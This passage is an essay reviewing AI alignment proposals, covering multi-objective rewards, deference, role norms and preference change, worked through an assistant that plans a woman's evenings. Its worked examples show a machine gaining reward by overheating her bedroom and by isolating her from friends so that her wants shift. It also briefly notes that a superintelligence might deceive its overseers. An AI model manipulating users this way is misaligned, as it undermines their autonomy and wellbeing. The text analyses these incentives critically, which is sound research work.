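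Their practical arguments are stronger. A machine that has learned only total scores has no record of how much of an evening's value came from fitness and how much from rest, so it has to learn again when their importance changes. A machine that keeps the scores separate can work out good plans for many different weightings in advance, and switch when the woman has slept badly. Separate scores also make mistakes easier to diagnose. Vamplew and colleagues propose a cycle in which the machine computes the best plan for each possible trade-off, selects one and carries it out, and an overseer then reviews the results. If the woman complains that she never saw her sister last month, the overseer can check whether company had too little weight or whether family was missing from the list.

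The main weakness of the design is that a vector doesn't determine a choice, so somebody still has to supply a rule for trading off company against quiet. The machine Vamplew and colleagues describe has such a rule when it goes into use, so their dispute with Silver and his co-authors is narrower than it looks. Each side claims that its method is more general. Vamplew and colleagues note that a single reward is a vector with one entry, but a designer who knows how to combine the entries can turn the vector into a single reward. Keeping the vector is worthwhile when the designer doesn't know the rule yet, expects it to change, or wants other people to be able to see and correct it.

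Vamplew and colleagues also think that a vector of rewards is safer than a single reward. Silver and colleagues imagine a machine that gets a reward for each round pebble it collects and, to collect more, learns about tides, builds tools and persuades people to help. They present this as a route to general intelligence. Vamplew and colleagues compare it to the thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine uses up everything on Earth to make paperclips. The danger is real for any machine that maximises without limit, but a second reward for safety helps only if the designers remember to include it and define it correctly. Vamplew and colleagues admit that a superintelligent machine with several objectives might still deceive its overseers.

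### A machine that asks

A designer can leave the machine's ranking incomplete where the woman's is incomplete. The machine would hold several utility functions and act on its own only when all of them rank the same option highest. With the two weightings of company and quiet used earlier, it would add a lift home to her dinner without asking, because both weightings rank dinner with a lift above dinner without one. It would ask before replacing dinner with an evening at home, because one weighting ranks dinner higher and the other ranks the evening at home higher.

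The best argument for this design is that it doesn't invent preferences for people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone choosing between a democratic country where she risks poverty and a rich one without political freedom. She may have no view about which is better overall. A machine with a complete ranking would still place one above the other, and might steer her towards it before she had made up her mind. Vamplew and colleagues recommend deferring for safety. In their example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory, and the machine has never had to weigh an animal's life against production. They say it should call a responsible person, or shut down safely if nobody answers.

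Questions have a cost, however. Suppose the machine thinks the woman is equally likely to have either weighting this evening.

| Option | Weights 0.6, 0.4 | Weights 0.4, 0.6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner with a lift home | 2.88 | 2.32 | 2.60 |
| Evening at home | 1.60 | 2.40 | 2.00 |
| Ask, then do what she prefers | 2.88 | 2.40 | 2.64 |

Asking her about dinner is worth only 0.04 more than guessing, which probably isn't enough to justify interrupting her at work. If the choice were where she would live for the next thousand evenings, and the same scores applied to each evening, asking would be worth 40 more. So a machine that asked whenever its utility functions disagreed would ask too often about small things. It also shouldn't wake the woman to ask whether she wants to sleep. Sometimes there is no time to ask, as when the parrot flies into the production line, and the machine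 has to act at once and report afterwards.

The calculation assumes that one of the weightings is correct this evening and that she can say which. If she has no settled weighting, the machine has nothing to discover, and her answer may depend on how it phrases the question. Kanwal and Tran treat asking people what they want as a way of influencing it, so a machine that frequently asks is also influencing the wants it is trying to learn.

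One reply is that the machine can treat her answer as a decision instead of a measurement. It would present both options fairly, do what she says, and not conclude that she will want the same next week. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly expect a good assistant to help people understand a hard choice and stay neutral about the answer. For small choices, she could give the machine a standing rule, such as keeping whatever is already in the diary. It would then ask her far fewer questions, but it would favour whichever invitation came first.

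### Norms for the machine's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't think a machine should aim to satisfy preferences. A preference ranks one option above another but doesn't include the reason, so it is a poor guide to new situations. They argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, which makes a preference useful evidence about those values but not what a machine should serve.

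They model a human choice as three steps: evaluate, commensurate, decide. The woman first evaluates dinner and an evening at home separately, by how much company and how much quiet each offers. She then commensurates, combining these judgments as far as she can in the circumstances. She might weigh them against each other, insist on a minimum of quiet and then get as much company as possible, or find that she can't compare them. Finally she decides using the resulting ranking, even if it has gaps. People don't repeat these steps every evening, because the result can become a habit.

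The model describes people, but a machine could use it to work out what carries over from one situation to another. The woman's understanding of good company probably lasts for years, while the trade-off she made on Thursday may apply only to that week.

It is hard to infer people's values from their choices. Edelman (2021), in *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, suggests asking people whether they would be happy for a clone to do an activity for them. If a woman would gladly send a clone to the gym and receive the fitness herself, going to the gym is only a means to an end. If she would want to go anyway, it is closer to what Edelman calls a value. He would give more weight to choices that express people's values than to those they make under pressure, like taking a miserable job to feed their children. His draft presents the clone question as a way to define values, and he doesn't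 claim that anyone could run such interviews on a large scale.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a machine should follow the norms appropriate to its role. A personal trainer who hears that the woman is tired may fairly encourage her to come to the gym anyway. An assistant who keeps her diary should move the class when she asks, and perhaps mention that it is the third time this month. The two respond differently because they have different jobs, even though they know the same things about her wants. For a general-purpose assistant, the proposed norms include admitting uncertainty about what someone wants, not manipulating her as her values change, and refusing to harm others on her behalf. These norms can stay the same even if her wants change between Monday and Thursday.

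They add that AI companies already do something like this, even when they say they are training on preferences. When people compare a chatbot's responses, they usually judge which is more helpful or less harmful, rather than which they would enjoy more. Most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, but some of them might also say that a chatbot shouldn't do so.

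Knowing the norms of a good assistant isn't enough to decide whether to book the gym or leave the evening free. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that the machine must still learn each user's preferences, and say that this is separate from learning how to help. Their proposal therefore adds to the other designs more than it replaces them. The machine still needs some way to represent what the woman wants, and the norms limit what it may do with that information.

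People may also disagree about who should set the norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate them. Suppose the woman's machine invites friends to her flat when her flatmate needs to study. To add up their utilities, the machine would need a common scale for her enjoyment and his annoyance. They could instead agree that guests leave by ten on weeknights, which doesn't require such a scale.

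If the people a machine serves can't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that it could follow rules they would accept in a fair negotiation. They also say that where a system hardly affects anybody else, each person can run their own. The appeal to a hypothetical agreement is less convincing. Somebody has to predict what the woman and her flatmate would accept, which depends partly on what each of them wants, and the company that built the machine will probably make that prediction. Smart and colleagues quote a paper's complaint that a small group of AI researchers already chooses the values that most systems learn. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call for democratic bodies with authority over AI, which would answer this objection if they existed and had real power. Their most persuasive point is that adding up everyone's preferences also requires someone to decide how much each person counts,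 and that people are more likely to agree on a rule about guests than on a scale for happiness.

### When the machine can change what she wants

So far the machine has taken the woman's circumstances as given and looked for the best evening in them. But it also controls her heating. As before, her best evening is worth 2.8 after a short night and 2.1 after a long one, or 2.45 on average if both kinds of night are equally likely. Suppose overheating the bedroom raises the chance of a short night to 80 percent. The average rises to

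0.8 × 2.8 + 0.2 × 2.1 = 2.66,

so a machine that maximises this score will overheat her bedroom. She will then be delighted to go to bed early.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a context manipulation incentive. It arises because the machine adds up scores from different contexts, and some contexts are easier to score well in. The woman's choices don't justify comparing scores across contexts, because she only chose between evenings that followed the same kind of night.

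They suggest building a machine whose preferences are complete only within a context. It would rank two plans if the woman slept the same way in both, and have no preference between them if she didn't. It would therefore choose the best evening after each kind of night, but have no reason to cause a particular kind of night. But it would have no reason to turn the heating down on a hot night either, even though she would probably appreciate it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues said in 2024 that it was unclear how to build such preferences into a machine at scale.

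Sleep is temporary, but the machine might also change the woman more permanently. Suppose she now gives company a weight of 0.8 and quiet 0.2. Dinner scores 4 for company and 1 for quiet, as before, and an evening at home scores 0 and 4. Friends sometimes cancel, so only three-quarters of the dinners the machine arranges take place. If the machine declined every invitation, she might gradually lose interest in company, until her weights were 0.2 for company and 0.8 for quiet. Without the machine, she would spend half her evenings with friends. The table shows the average value of an evening under each plan.

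| Plan | By her present weights | By the weights she might come to have |
|---|---|---|
| No machine | 2.10 | 2.40 |
| Arrange dinners | 2.75 | 2.00 |
| Decline every invitation | 0.80 | 3.20 |

A machine that scores each evening by what she wants at the time can do better in the long run by isolating her. Arranging dinners scores 2.75 an evening as long as her weights stay the same. Declining invitations scores only 0.8 at first, but 3.2 once her weights have changed. If they change all at once after 30 evenings, the machine makes up the shortfall after another 130, a little over five months in all. In the model of the social media feed, the user's reflective self kept wanting to leave, but here she would have no objection to her isolation once her weights had changed.

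The designer could tell the machine to keep serving the wants the user has now, and it would arrange dinners with friends. But people also change for good reasons. If she has a baby next year and wants quiet evenings, the machine would still be arranging those dinners.

Micah Carroll and colleagues studied this problem in 2024 with a model in which a person's reward function can change over time and the machine's actions can influence it. As Kanwal and Tran explain, the model shows that different training methods in common use favour the wants a person has at different times. A machine that learns by watching her serves the wants she had when it watched. A machine trained on feedback she gives after the event serves the wants she ends up with, and a recommender that maximises engagement serves the wants she has in the moment.

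Carroll and colleagues also considered a cautious rule, under which a machine may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every reward function the person might have. This rules out declining all her invitations, which is worse than doing nothing by her present weights, and arranging dinners, which is worse by the weights she might come to have. The only option left is to do nothing, which the rule always allows. Kanwal and Tran conclude that the rule would often lead to inaction in practice.

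The "Constructive Alignment" proposal accepts that a machine will influence what people want and tries to limit how it does so. The machine still maximises a single quantity, its estimate of a person's well-being over time, within several limits. It shouldn't create too much conflict between her immediate wants and her longer-term commitments, and she should be able to look back and endorse what happened. It mustn't shift her preferences too far from where they would otherwise have gone, or make her factual beliefs less accurate. When its estimate of what she wants is uncertain, it should keep her options open.

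The isolated woman's case shows why they need more than one limit. By the end she likes quiet evenings, so she might look back on the declined invitations and approve. The limit on looking back would then let the machine isolate her, because that limit applies her final preferences to the past. The limit on shifting her preferences would catch the change, because the weight she gives company would be 0.2 instead of the 0.8 it would have been without the machine, a difference of 0.6.

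That limit also has problems. Kanwal and Tran cap the gap between the two sets of preferences at every moment, as well as the total of those gaps over time. The first cap, as written, limits the size of the gap rather than how quickly it grows, although they describe it as a limit on speed. The second penalises any lasting change, however small. A gap of 0.05 that never closes would use up an allowance of 5 in 100 evenings, even if the machine had only introduced her to a choir she loves.

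They also leave open how to measure the gap, how large it may be, and what to compare the machine with. They suggest that an educational system might be compared with a human tutor, and they accept that no intervention can be the wrong baseline for someone who is already addicted. Their workshop paper is a sketch and doesn't test any of the limits. They would apply the strictest limits only to systems with a lot of influence, so an app that just lists gym times could do without them.

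A company with many users could at least estimate the comparison for a machine like the woman's. It could turn off automatic replies to invitations for a randomly chosen group. After a year, it could turn them off for everyone and ask both groups to choose between evenings with friends and evenings at home. A difference between the groups would show how far the machine had changed what people want, but not which group was better off.
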